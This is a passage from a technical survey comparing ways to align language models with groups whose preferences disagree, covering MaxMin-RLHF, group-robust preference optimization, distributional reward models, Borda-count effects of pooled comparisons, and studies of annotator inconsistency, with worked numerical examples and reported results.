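Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method improves the minority's win rate by over 33%. This matches group P1B's relative rise from 45.08% to 60%, a gain of about 15 percentage points. The other two minorities gained 10 or 11 points over the 10:1 baseline, and no majority's win rate fell.

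The comparison with the 10:1 baseline may overstate the method's advantage. The paper describes learning the two group reward models from evenly divided annotators and gives one MaxMin result per dataset, whereas the 10:1 baseline learned from a lopsided pool. The average gain across the six groups is 6.7 points over the 10:1 baseline but only 2.9 over the 1:1 baseline. A win rate from 50 independent comparisons has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of the gains over the 1:1 baseline could be due to chance. The comparison also does not show how the method performs when few annotators represent the minority, a case in which *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) questions its fairness.

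The results for P3 are also odd because friendly and unfriendly answers are close to opposites, yet MaxMin-RLHF beat the original model by both standards. If both groups received the same answers, GPT-4 must have judged some of them better by both standards. Part of the improvement may therefore come from general quality or a bias in the judge, and have little to do with settling a conflict.

### The missing baseline

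MaxMin-RLHF differs from its baselines both in learning a separate reward for each group and in training on the lowest one. Training a policy on the average of the two learned rewards would separate these effects, but Chakraborty and colleagues report no such policy. Their appendix adds only the clustering results and the delivery robot. In the film-review task, the average would also favour short, positive reviews, so the experiment cannot show that the minimum was necessary.

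Averaging group rewards is sometimes not enough, even when the rewards are accurate. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a limited budget for collecting feedback. It proves that for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there are two groups whose requirements can both be met within the budget, but maximizing their mean utility gives one group a utility of only $\delta$ when it requires 1. How often such cases arise in language model training is an empirical question.

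Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, come closest to the missing experiment. They predict each group's answers to questions from two surveys separately, reward a policy for matching them, and compare ways of combining the rewards. One survey covers people in many countries, and the other demographic groups in the United States. The policies are three small language models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters.

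The results do not clearly favour the minimum. When the policies had to predict how answers were distributed within each country, averaging was competitive for the two larger models but did markedly worse for the smallest, both overall and for the worst-off group. When the policies had to rank the answers instead, the minimum recovered some of the worst-off group's score but lowered the average across groups.

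An adaptive rule, which gives more weight to groups with lower past scores, usually did better than either. With two groups whose running scores are 0.8 and 0.7, the second gets about 73% of the weight. Once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the rule switches to a plain average. In the ranking task on the American survey, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.499 on average with this rule and 0.434 with the minimum. The worst-off group did slightly better with the minimum, scoring 0.294 rather than 0.285.

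One reason another rule can beat the minimum for the worst-off group is that Srewa and colleagues take the minimum for each question, whereas MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' average scores over many prompts. Suppose one policy gives two groups 0.9 and 0.5 on one question and 0.5 and 0.9 on the next. Both groups average 0.7, but the lowest score on each question is 0.5. A policy that gives everyone 0.6 on both questions has a higher minimum on each question, so the question-level rule selects it over the compromise in which the groups take turns, even though both groups end up worse off.

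These scores also measure how closely a model reproduces a group's predicted survey answers. A group could be accurately represented in this sense and still benefit little from the model.

### The minimum as a weighted sum

Wang and colleagues show more directly what the minimum contributes. With a drift penalty, one can reverse the order of the max-min problem: find the best policy for every set of weights on the normalized rewards, then pick the weights for which that best value is lowest. The resulting policy is

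$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k^*},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the best policy for reward $k$ alone and $\lambda_k^*$ is its adversarial weight. If one policy gives a response odds of 20 to 1 over another, a second policy gives it odds of 1 to 4, and their weights are 0.386 and 0.614, the combined odds are about 1.4 to 1.

MPO trains the separate policies first, then searches for the weights without further reinforcement learning. This saves computation but requires enough memory to hold all the policies, and adding a preference requires a new search.

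The formula also shows why the missing baseline matters, since a max-min policy is the best policy for some weighted average of the rewards. Once developers have separate rewards, taking the minimum only changes the weights. In Wang and colleagues' film-review experiment, the search found weights of 0.386 for sentiment and 0.614 for brevity, compared with 0.5 each in an equal average. If Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment had produced similar weights, much of the benefit could have come from learning the rewards separately.

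Wang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful, harmless and humorous. They compared MPO with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which combines separately trained models with equal weights. Under the stronger drift penalty, each method's lowest win rate against the reference model across the three goals was 53.1% for MPO, 50.0% for Reward Soups and 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF. Under the weaker penalty, the figures were 46.3%, 44.8% and 44.6%. Equal weighting therefore did at least as well as MaxMin-RLHF on the worst-performing goal, which MaxMin-RLHF is designed to improve. However, MaxMin-RLHF used different reward models and a different training algorithm from the other two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

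Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour are qualities of a response, and no group is worst off when humour scores lowest. A developer might still want a minimum standard for each quality, but Sen's rule supports one only if different people care about different qualities.

Under the weaker penalty, humour received a learned weight of almost zero. Wang and colleagues explain that the policy trained for harmlessness was already humorous enough. If the rewards represented groups, a zero weight would mean that a group needed no extra help because serving the others already kept it from being the worst off, not that the policy had ignored its interests.

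### Between the average and the minimum

Developers can also choose something between equal weighting and a strict minimum. *Projection Optimization* (2025) obtains MaxMin-RLHF as the limit of a family of aggregation rules, and *Who Should We Listen to More?* reaches the max-min allocation by lowering one parameter of a welfare function. The adaptive rule of Srewa and colleagues builds on another such family, which they take from Chanwoo Park and colleagues:

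$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\alpha r_i}\right).$$

Here $r_i$ is the score for person or group $i$. With $\alpha=-1/\tau$, this is the softened minimum that Hahami and colleagues derived for a pessimistic developer, except that Park's rule averages over people instead of over the developer's beliefs about a reward. For the hundred people in the earlier example, $\alpha=-1$ therefore puts C first, as $\tau=1$ did for the developer. The developer who chose C over B accepted a small risk on behalf of one user, whereas choosing C for the hundred people means that the ten give something up so that the ninety can gain.

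## Group Robust Preference Optimization, where the policy is told which group is asking

In the example of the hundred people, the max-min choice costs each of the ninety five points for the sake of the ten, but only because everyone gets the same response. A system that knows who is asking can avoid this. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, attach a group label to every prompt, so that the policy can answer each group differently. They still train for the group with the worst result, but the label removes most of the conflict that the minimum would otherwise have to settle. (The method shares its initials with Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.)

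### A game over group losses

Write $x_g$ for a prompt with the label of group $g$ attached, such as the name of a country. The method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), so it needs no separate reward model. The loss for group $g$ is

$$L_g(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{D_g}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_g)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x_g)}\right)\right],$$

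where $D_g$ holds the group's comparisons and $y$ is the response the annotator chose. This is the Bradley-Terry loss from the first section, with the policy's own probabilities supplying the scores. Training looks for the policy whose highest group loss is lowest:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{g} L_g(\pi) = \min_{\pi} \max_{\alpha} \sum_{g} \alpha_g L_g(\pi).$$

The $\alpha_g$ are adversarial weights. Ramesh and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player adjusts the policy to lower the weighted loss and the other adjusts the weights to raise it. Each training step draws one comparison, notes its group $g$ and its loss $\ell$, and multiplies that group's weight:

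$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\left(\eta\, \frac{N}{N_g}\, \ell\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size, $N_g$ is the number of comparisons from the group and $N$ is the total. The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for small groups coming up less often. The algorithm then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the policy on the same comparison, in proportion to the group's new weight.

Because the updates multiply, a group's weight depends on all its losses so far. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and their average losses stay at 0.9 and 0.5. With $\eta = 0.5$, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's grows by a factor of about 1.22 per step, and after ten steps the first group has about 88% of the weight. In practice the extra weight should lower the group's loss, which slows this growth. For policies that train only their final layer, Ramesh and colleagues prove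 that the worst-group loss approaches its lowest possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. The bound is looser when the smallest group supplies a smaller share of the data.

MaxMin-RLHF compares how highly each group scores the policy, whereas these losses measure how well the policy predicts each group's choices. Because only differences between responses enter the loss, the groups' scores don't need a common zero point. However, a group can have a high loss without being badly served. If 95% of a group's members choose the same response, a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.20, but if they split evenly, no predictor can get below 0.69. The weights then shift toward the divided group even when the policy can do nothing more for it.

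### What the label changes

Take again the population in which 60% prefer $y$ by three points and 40% prefer $y'$ by three, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that chooses each response half the time. Without labels, the max-min policy gave $y$ a probability of 50% and left both groups 0.86 short of their best value. With labels, the policy can give $y$ a probability of 95% when someone from the majority asks and 5% when someone from the minority does. Both gaps disappear. The losses change as follows:

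| Training | Loss for the 60% | Loss for the 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No label, lowest average loss | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| No label, lowest worst-group loss | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Label, either objective | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Without the label, changing the objective gives the minority 0.19 more and the majority 0.15 less. Adding the label helps both groups far more than that.

The argument behind Proposition 2 in the 2024 preprint shows that this holds in general. Let $\pi^*$ be the ordinary optimum for labelled prompts. As with the alignment gap in the previous section, any policy falls short of it by $\beta$ times a KL divergence:

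$$J_g(\pi) = J_g(\pi^*) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x_g}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_g)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x_g)\big)\big].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the ordinary optimum $\pi^*$ is best for every group, including the one that does worst. In the proposition, Ramesh and colleagues use this to show that adding a minimum over groups to the policy objective leads to the same training loss as leaving it out. In the published version, they conclude that a naive minimum at that stage does not improve robustness, and they apply the minimum to the preference loss instead.

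But the same reasoning applies to the preference loss. A policy that can treat every labelled prompt separately can minimize each group's loss separately, which also minimizes the highest group loss. Moving the minimum from one stage to the other matters only if something stops the policy from fitting every group.

Maximizing the minimum also doesn't uniquely select the ordinary optimum. In the example with responses A, B and C, a labelled policy can give B to the ten people, who score it at 4, and A to the ninety, who score it at 9. If it gave B or C to the ninety instead, the lowest score would still be 4. All three policies are therefore max-min optimal, even though two of them make the ninety worse off without benefiting anyone.

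Some conflicts remain even with perfect group labels. Ramesh and colleagues illustrate their method with a prompt asking whether social media platforms should enforce stricter regulations. One group prefers a response in favour, citing misinformation, and the other prefers one against, citing free speech. A policy that is told which group is asking can give each group the response it prefers. But a platform can have only one set of rules, so a system that writes those rules would still face the original conflict.

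### Who bears the remaining error

Real policies are trained on limited data and share parameters across groups, so lowering one group's loss can raise another's. The minimum then determines which group bears more of the error. The simulations in the 2024 paper mainly test this case.

Two groups choose among eight responses, and a policy learns from 300 comparisons. The formulas assign every response exactly the same reward for both groups, which look different only because their data present the relevant features in a different order. The policy struggles because it must use one set of coefficients for both orderings, and no single set fits both.

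One of the baselines weights each comparison inversely to its group's size, so that the groups have equal total weight. The MaxMin-RLHF experiments lacked a baseline of this kind. When the groups differed only in size (80% and 20% of the data), equal weighting did nearly as well as the worst-case objective. When one group's comparisons were also harder to learn, the worst-case objective produced a clearly lower worst-group loss.

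In a further variant, the groups' rewards differ, but the policy receives identical features for both groups and so cannot tell them apart. Ramesh and colleagues tested their method with DPO and with identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses a squared loss to discourage overconfidence. With groups of equal size but unequal difficulty, the DPO version chose the best responses for the worst group. The IPO version achieved a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but chose worse responses, which they attributed to overfitting.

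### Five countries

For real data, Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan, and held out a tenth of the data for testing. Each prompt named a country and asked for the opinion of people there. The country's most popular answer was the preferred response, and a random alternative was the rejected one.

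The policy was Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. After one pass of supervised training, the researchers compared ordinary IPO with the group-robust version over five random seeds. The loss for each comparison is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is how far training has raised the log odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.01$ the target for $h$ is 50, so a policy that has not moved from the reference model has a loss of 2,500. Ramesh and colleagues plot the results without printing exact values. The worst country's test loss fell within a range of roughly 1,600 to 2,000, and its accuracy at ranking the two answers rose within a range of roughly 70% to 75%. The gap between the best and worst countries also narrowed.

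These gains were measured on few questions. A tenth of Egypt's data is 57 questions, so an improvement of five percentage points is about three questions. The experiment also has no equal-weighting baseline, so it doesn't show whether the minimum was necessary.

The worst results came from the second and fifth groups. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, which both had more data than India or China. Gemma was already less accurate on these two groups before preference training. The extra weight therefore went to groups that were hard to predict rather than to small ones.

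The countries probably weren't in conflict either. A model can correctly report both what most Egyptians think and what most Japanese people think, just as it can learn both physics and chemistry. Ramesh and colleagues suggest school subjects like these as another use of their method. People within each country did disagree, but the training data left this out, since an answer chosen by 51% of people was marked as preferred just like one chosen by 99%.

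### Where "robust" comes from

The word "robust" comes from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst of several data distributions it might face. Researchers have applied this idea to groups for different reasons. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) used it to pursue fairness without records of who belongs to which group, and cites the philosopher John Rawls. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) mainly addressed spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in most of the training data but fail elsewhere.

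In one dataset used by Sagawa and colleagues, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can do well by looking at the background. Only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues treated these images as a separate group and trained the model to minimize the highest group loss. Their uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups, like those of Chakraborty and colleagues and Ramesh and colleagues, but their groups consist of images, which have no claim to fair treatment.

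Sagawa and colleagues also found that the group-robust objective often made no difference. On celebrity photographs, ordinary training identified hair colour with 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% for the worst group, while group-robust training gave 94.7% and 41.1%. Both models had fitted the training data almost perfectly, which left almost no training error to redistribute. When the researchers added a strong penalty that prevented a perfect fit, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with group-robust training.

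Their model did not receive the group label at test time, and in principle did not need it, because a photograph has the same correct class whichever group it belongs to. But two groups can prefer different responses to the same prompt, so fitting both perfectly requires a group label.

Recent work uses "robust" even more broadly. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) discusses methods for flipped labels and corrupted comparisons under this heading. *DARC* (2026), which concerns how a model selects responses when people disagree, cites Ramesh et al. and Chakraborty et al. together for methods that protect against "noise and minority-group degradation." These two problems can call for opposite remedies. Developers should discount comparisons from careless annotators, but a group-robust method gives those comparisons more weight if they come from a group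 with high loss.

### An unknown mix of users

The history also suggests that the formula can be used to address a third question, which is what mix of users the system will meet, besides which hypothesis is right and whose interests should count. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, studied this question for models that learn from data on many separate devices. They imagine a developer whose data come mostly from expensive phones, where 70% of users have technical jobs. Most people own other phones, and only 5% of those users have such jobs, so a model fitted to the training data may work badly for the public.

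If $q_k$ is the share of future users from group $k$, a policy's average value to those users is $\sum_k q_k J_k(\pi)$. The lowest this average can be over all possible mixes of groups is $\min_k J_k(\pi)$, so a developer who knows nothing about the shares and maximizes the worst case is again using the max-min objective. The groups are real, as on the distributive reading, but the developer is uncertain about their shares of future users.

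The developer usually knows something about the group proportions. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) describes the method of Ramesh and colleagues as protection against changes in these proportions, and limits how far they can move from the training data. With two groups, this limit, called the radius, is the largest share of users that can shift from one group to the other. Suppose 90% of the training population fits model 1 from the earlier example, and the policy has no group labels. With a radius of 0.2, at least 70% of future users will fit model 1. The worst-case averages are then 6.6 for response A, 5.1 for C and 4 for B. B ranks first only when the radius exceeds 0.57, which allows the 90% majority to shrink to less than a third of users.

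Even this assumes that the developer should plan for the worst mix. The average value is linear in the shares, so a developer who can assign probabilities to the mixes and wants the best expected average needs only each group's expected share, however uncertain the shares are. Full max-min makes sense if the developer has no credible probabilities, cannot rule out a population drawn almost entirely from one group, and cannot correct the model later. A company that trains a model for customers whose data it never sees might be in this position, but a service that receives a group label with every prompt can count its users in each group and retrain.

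This argument protects small groups, as a fairness argument would, but only because they might turn out to be large. If the developer learns that exactly 90% of users will fit model 1, they no longer have a reason for caution and will pick A, leaving the other 10% with a score of 1. An egalitarian objection to A would be just as strong as before.

The choice of groups also matters. *Fairness-aware Agnostic Federated Learning* (2020) notes that training only for the worst mix of devices "has no fairness guarantee" and adds a separate fairness constraint. For example, if a minority makes up a tenth of the users on every device, it makes up a tenth of every mix, so reweighting the devices cannot give it more influence.

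Mohri and colleagues connect their formula to fairness in a separate step. They let the groups be protected categories, such as genders, and call the goal of minimizing the highest loss among them "good-intent fairness." They add that this cannot correct bias in the data. If employers have underpaid women, a model can predict both men's and women's salaries accurately and still reproduce the discrimination.

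### Blending the average and the worst case

Ramesh and colleagues concede that their objective "might be overly conservative" and can lower average performance. They also report that it offers no significant advantage when groups supply similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. Their remedy is a blend:

$$(1-\chi) \sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g L_g(\pi).$$

The developer chooses the weights $\mu_g$, which can be equal, and sets $\chi$ between 0 and 1. Group $g$'s total weight then cannot fall below $(1-\chi)\mu_g$, however low its loss. In simulations, raising $\chi$ from 0 to 1 lowered the worst group's loss but increased the average loss. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose $\chi$ for a particular application.

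If the developer uses the blend because they are unsure about the mix of users, $\chi$ can be the share of future users whose groups are unpredictable, and evidence about those users can help set it. For the hundred people without labels, with the two groups weighted by size, A remains the best response until $\chi$ reaches about 0.56, and B becomes best only above 0.63. If the aim is fairness, $\chi$ is how much extra priority the worst-off group deserves, which can't be determined by forecasting user numbers.

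*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) studies a similar trade-off in choosing among trained AI models. A maximal lottery assigns each model a probability so that no single model would, on average, win a majority of votes against a model drawn from the lottery. The data come from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For the five pairs of models that divided voters most, two randomly chosen groups favoured opposite models 42% to 47% of the time. This was typically because one model won on English prompts and the other on prompts in languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian. The robust version allows the group proportions to vary within a radius. Increasing the radius raised the worst group's win rate on held-out votes and modestly lowered the rates of the best-performing groups. A service that can recognize a prompt's language could avoid much of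 this trade-off by sending the prompt to the model that speakers of that language prefer.

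## Distributional preference learning, where disagreement is treated as risk

A service can route prompts by language because the language is visible in the prompt, but much of what divides annotators is not visible in the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning information that affects a comparison but that the reward model never receives. They imagine a chatbot advising college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model doesn't receive users' incomes, so it learns only that users tend to dislike this information. Training then removes advice that is a minor distraction for most students but that others need to afford college.

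Hidden context includes who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, facts available to them but not to the model, and lapses that would lead the same person to answer differently next time. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose handling all of these by predicting a spread of scores for each response and avoiding responses whose scores might be very low. They call this risk aversion. But a low score may be a risk to one user or a certain loss to some users, depending on where the spread comes from.

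### The ranking that pooled comparisons produce

As responses A, B and C showed, it may be impossible for one set of scores to fit all the pooled choice frequencies. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove which ranking training settles on. Suppose all pairs of $m$ responses come up equally often, data are unlimited, and the reward model can assign any scores. Then one response scores higher than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count,

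$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{y' \ne y} p(y \succ y'),$$

which is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

Suppose 60 annotators rank three responses in the order $y_1, y_2, y_3$ and 40 rank them $y_2, y_3, y_1$. Response $y_1$ beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its count is 0.6. Response $y_2$ beats $y_1$ 40% of the time and always beats $y_3$, so its count is 0.7 and it gets the highest score, although a majority prefers $y_1$. Without $y_3$ in the data, $y_1$ would have won. The 60 could also make $y_1$ win by falsely ranking $y_2$ last, which would lower its count to 0.4.

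For the hundred people in the earlier example, the counts are 0.88 for A, 0.48 for C and 0.14 for B. This order is the reverse of the max-min order.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda ranking. In one of its examples, raising a response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two responses, even with unlimited data. In another, a third of users strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Given this example's rewards, max-min would also choose them, so a developer could mistake a side effect of pooling for an egalitarian compromise.

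Shirali and colleagues also object to max-min itself. They prove, under mild assumptions, that only a weighted sum of different users' rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. Max-min does not, because comparisons don't determine each person's zero point, as the first section showed. To answer the objection, a developer would need other evidence about how well off people are.

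### Predicting a spread of scores

One version of distributional preference learning predicts a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(y)$ for each response and assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{\sigma(y)^2+\sigma(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A categorical version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two separate camps. Both versions learn from ordinary comparisons, with no record of the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that the spread does not measure uncertainty from limited data. Unlike the spread of a reward ensemble, it need not shrink as data accumulate.

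They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators were asked to choose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The reward models were trained on the combined data, without information about which instruction the annotator had followed for each label.

The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The 0.01 quantile is the score that a response has a 1% chance of falling below.

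| Reward model | Training labels | Ranking by | Prefers harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | Score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | Score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | Score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
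| Categorical | Both | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking responses by the categorical model's low quantile roughly halved the standard model's error rate on jailbreaks but lowered accuracy by two points. The improvement came from the quantile, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when responses were ranked by mean score. The experiment only ranked existing responses and did not train a policy on the quantile, so the results do not show whether optimization would find harmful responses that the model wrongly gives a narrow spread.

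Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) later tested the mean-and-variance version in *Diverging Preferences*, with discouraging results. Trained on two datasets with several annotators per comparison, it predicted individual choices with 53.3% and 57.4% accuracy, compared with 64.8% and 67.8% for Bradley-Terry models trained on all the same annotators' labels. Their own version also learns from ties and from how strongly annotators preferred a response, and it allows one person's scores for two responses to be correlated. It reached 66.4% and 68.4% accuracy and was better at identifying divisive comparisons, though still far from reliable.

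### What a low quantile means

In the jailbreak experiment, much of the spread came from two criteria that both apply to every response. A low quantile then works like a pair of minimum standards, requiring a response to be neither very unhelpful nor very harmful. No group of people is worst off, and the developer isn't choosing between rival hypotheses about what anyone wants.

The outcome still depends on how the two scales compare. A refusal also has a low tail, because it is unhelpful, so it ranks higher only if the model gives the harmful answer an even lower tail. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a developer who knows which instruction each annotator followed could train two reward models and combine them explicitly. The quantile is useful when nobody recorded that information.

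Some of the variation in scores remained unexplained even when annotators had the same instructions. For the mean-and-variance model, the responses themselves explained an estimated 53% of the variation with both kinds of label, 89% with helpfulness labels alone and 77% with harmlessness labels alone. The quantile treats all of the unexplained variation alike.

If the spread comes from people with different values, the quantile sets how large a minority must be to count, even though it looks like a setting for caution. Ten of the hundred people score response A at 1, so the 0.01 quantiles are 1 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, and B wins, as it does under max-min. At the 0.2 quantile, the scores are 9 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, so A wins and the ten have no influence.

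Modelling scores with a normal distribution can obscure a minority's low scores, even when options are ranked by a lower quantile. Normal distributions with the true means and standard deviations for the hundred people have 0.05 quantiles of 4.25 for A, 4.00 for B and 4.22 for C. A ranks first, although a tenth of the population scores it at 1.

The method also doesn't track whose scores are in the tail, and the people who dislike one response may benefit most from the next. Scoring each response by a low quantile can therefore rule out a policy under which groups take turns and all do well on average, as can the question-level minimum that Srewa and colleagues tested. Avoiding low scores also helps nobody if they come from careless answers.

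Comparisons may not reveal which response has the wider spread. Suppose 74% of annotators prefer $x$ to $y$. The mean-and-variance model can fit this with means of 0.64 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, and a combined standard deviation of 1. If all the spread belongs to $x$, the 0.01 quantiles are $-1.68$ for $x$ and 0 for $y$, so $y$ ranks first. If it all belongs to $y$, the quantiles are 0.64 for $x$ and $-2.33$ for $y$, so $x$ ranks first. Comparing $x$ and $y$ with other responses would narrow the possibilities, but HH-RLHF has only two responses per conversation, so the model has to generalize from other conversations.

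Fang, Han and colleagues prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) that, if scores follow a bell curve, two rough quality labels per response can determine both the mean and the spread of the scores. The labels record whether a response passes a low threshold and whether it passes a high one. In their experiments, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the resulting scale reflects those models' standards.

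### Why a pooled ensemble cannot replace group models

Reward ensembles also produce a spread of scores, and it is tempting to read that spread as disagreement among people. Suppose 80% of annotators each prefer $x$ to $y$ with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer $y$ with probability 0.9. The pooled probability of choosing $x$ is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74,$$

which corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$. The minority's own difference is $\log(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.20$.

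Every ensemble member learns the pooled difference given enough data, as in the earlier 60–40 split. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training fits the pooled frequencies whatever process generated them. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, so the minority's value is about 45 standard errors away from it.

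Separate group models would give differences of 2.20 and $-2.20$. If each group's two scores average zero, $x$ and $y$ have the same minimum, so max-min ranks them equally. Every member of the pooled ensemble scores $x$ higher, so a developer would see agreement even though a fifth of the population strongly prefers $y$. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid this by clustering annotators, but that requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person.

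Developers can train an ensemble to represent disagreement. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) add reward models one at a time so that the weighted share of models preferring a response approaches the share of annotators who prefer it. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched these shares better than any single reward model that always picks one side. In the example above, models with 26% of the weight should prefer $y$, which is more than the minority's 20% because the majority also chooses $y$ a tenth of the time.

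The ensemble's members need not correspond to real groups. If two prompts each split annotators 80 to 20, anonymous data do not show whether the same people were outvoted both times. Infinitely many populations can produce the same shares, so the minimum over such an ensemble might protect a combination of views that nobody holds and miss a group that loses on every prompt. Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can drop members with extreme views with only a limited loss in the overall match, but a max-min objective could depend heavily on those members. They suggest other uses for the ensemble: showing people several answers, letting them choose a model, or sampling one at random.

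### Repeated questions and known annotators

Developers can learn more about disagreement by asking the same person twice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall share preferring each response. Here are three populations in which that share is 74% for $x$:

| Population | Two people give different answers | One person changes their answer | Would say "no preference" |
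|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks $x$ with probability 0.74 | 38% | 38% | 0% |
| 80% pick $x$ and 20% pick $y$, each with probability 0.9 | 38% | 18% | 0% |
| 48% always pick $x$, and 52% have no preference and guess | 38% | 26% | 52% |

The difference between the two rates of disagreement measures how much people's stable tendencies vary. It is zero in the first population and about 20 percentage points in the second. In the third it is 12 points even though nobody prefers $y$, so annotators also need the option to express no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeated questions and this option together identify the overall preference, the stable disagreement and the share with no preference.

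They tested this only on simulated data. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are related only through that person's stable views, so annotators who repeat their first answer from memory would seem more consistent than they are.

Real annotators can be quite inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people in many countries. When the same person rated nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, a person's ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

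These inconsistencies affected the aggregate results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Filtering out apparent noise can therefore change whose standard prevails. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

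Filtering out bad labels also doesn't solve the problem of genuine disagreement. *PrefMoE* (2026) compared two methods on simulated control tasks as the pool grew from 10 to 100 annotators. The method with a noise filter did much worse in the larger pool, while the performance of one that assigned different preferences to different parts of the model barely changed. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) discards logical contradictions as errors and models the remaining variation as disagreement, but only where annotators agree on which response is better, so its definition of disagreement excludes the 20% who prefer $y$.

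Most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied were neither errors nor deep conflicts of value. Annotators clearly diverged on 39% of comparisons in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of these cases, response length played a part in 38% and 44% respectively, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. A chatbot can often resolve such disagreements by asking what the user meant or how much detail they want, without sacrificing one group's interests to another's.

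Linking several answers to one annotator also helps in learning from the average reward across types of user. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons cannot identify this average. If each person gives two comparisons, they can partly correct DPO toward it. With feedback from every type on every comparison, they can learn the best policy for the average reward, but their method uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. They prove that no DPO-style loss can also use the others and still guarantee that policy.

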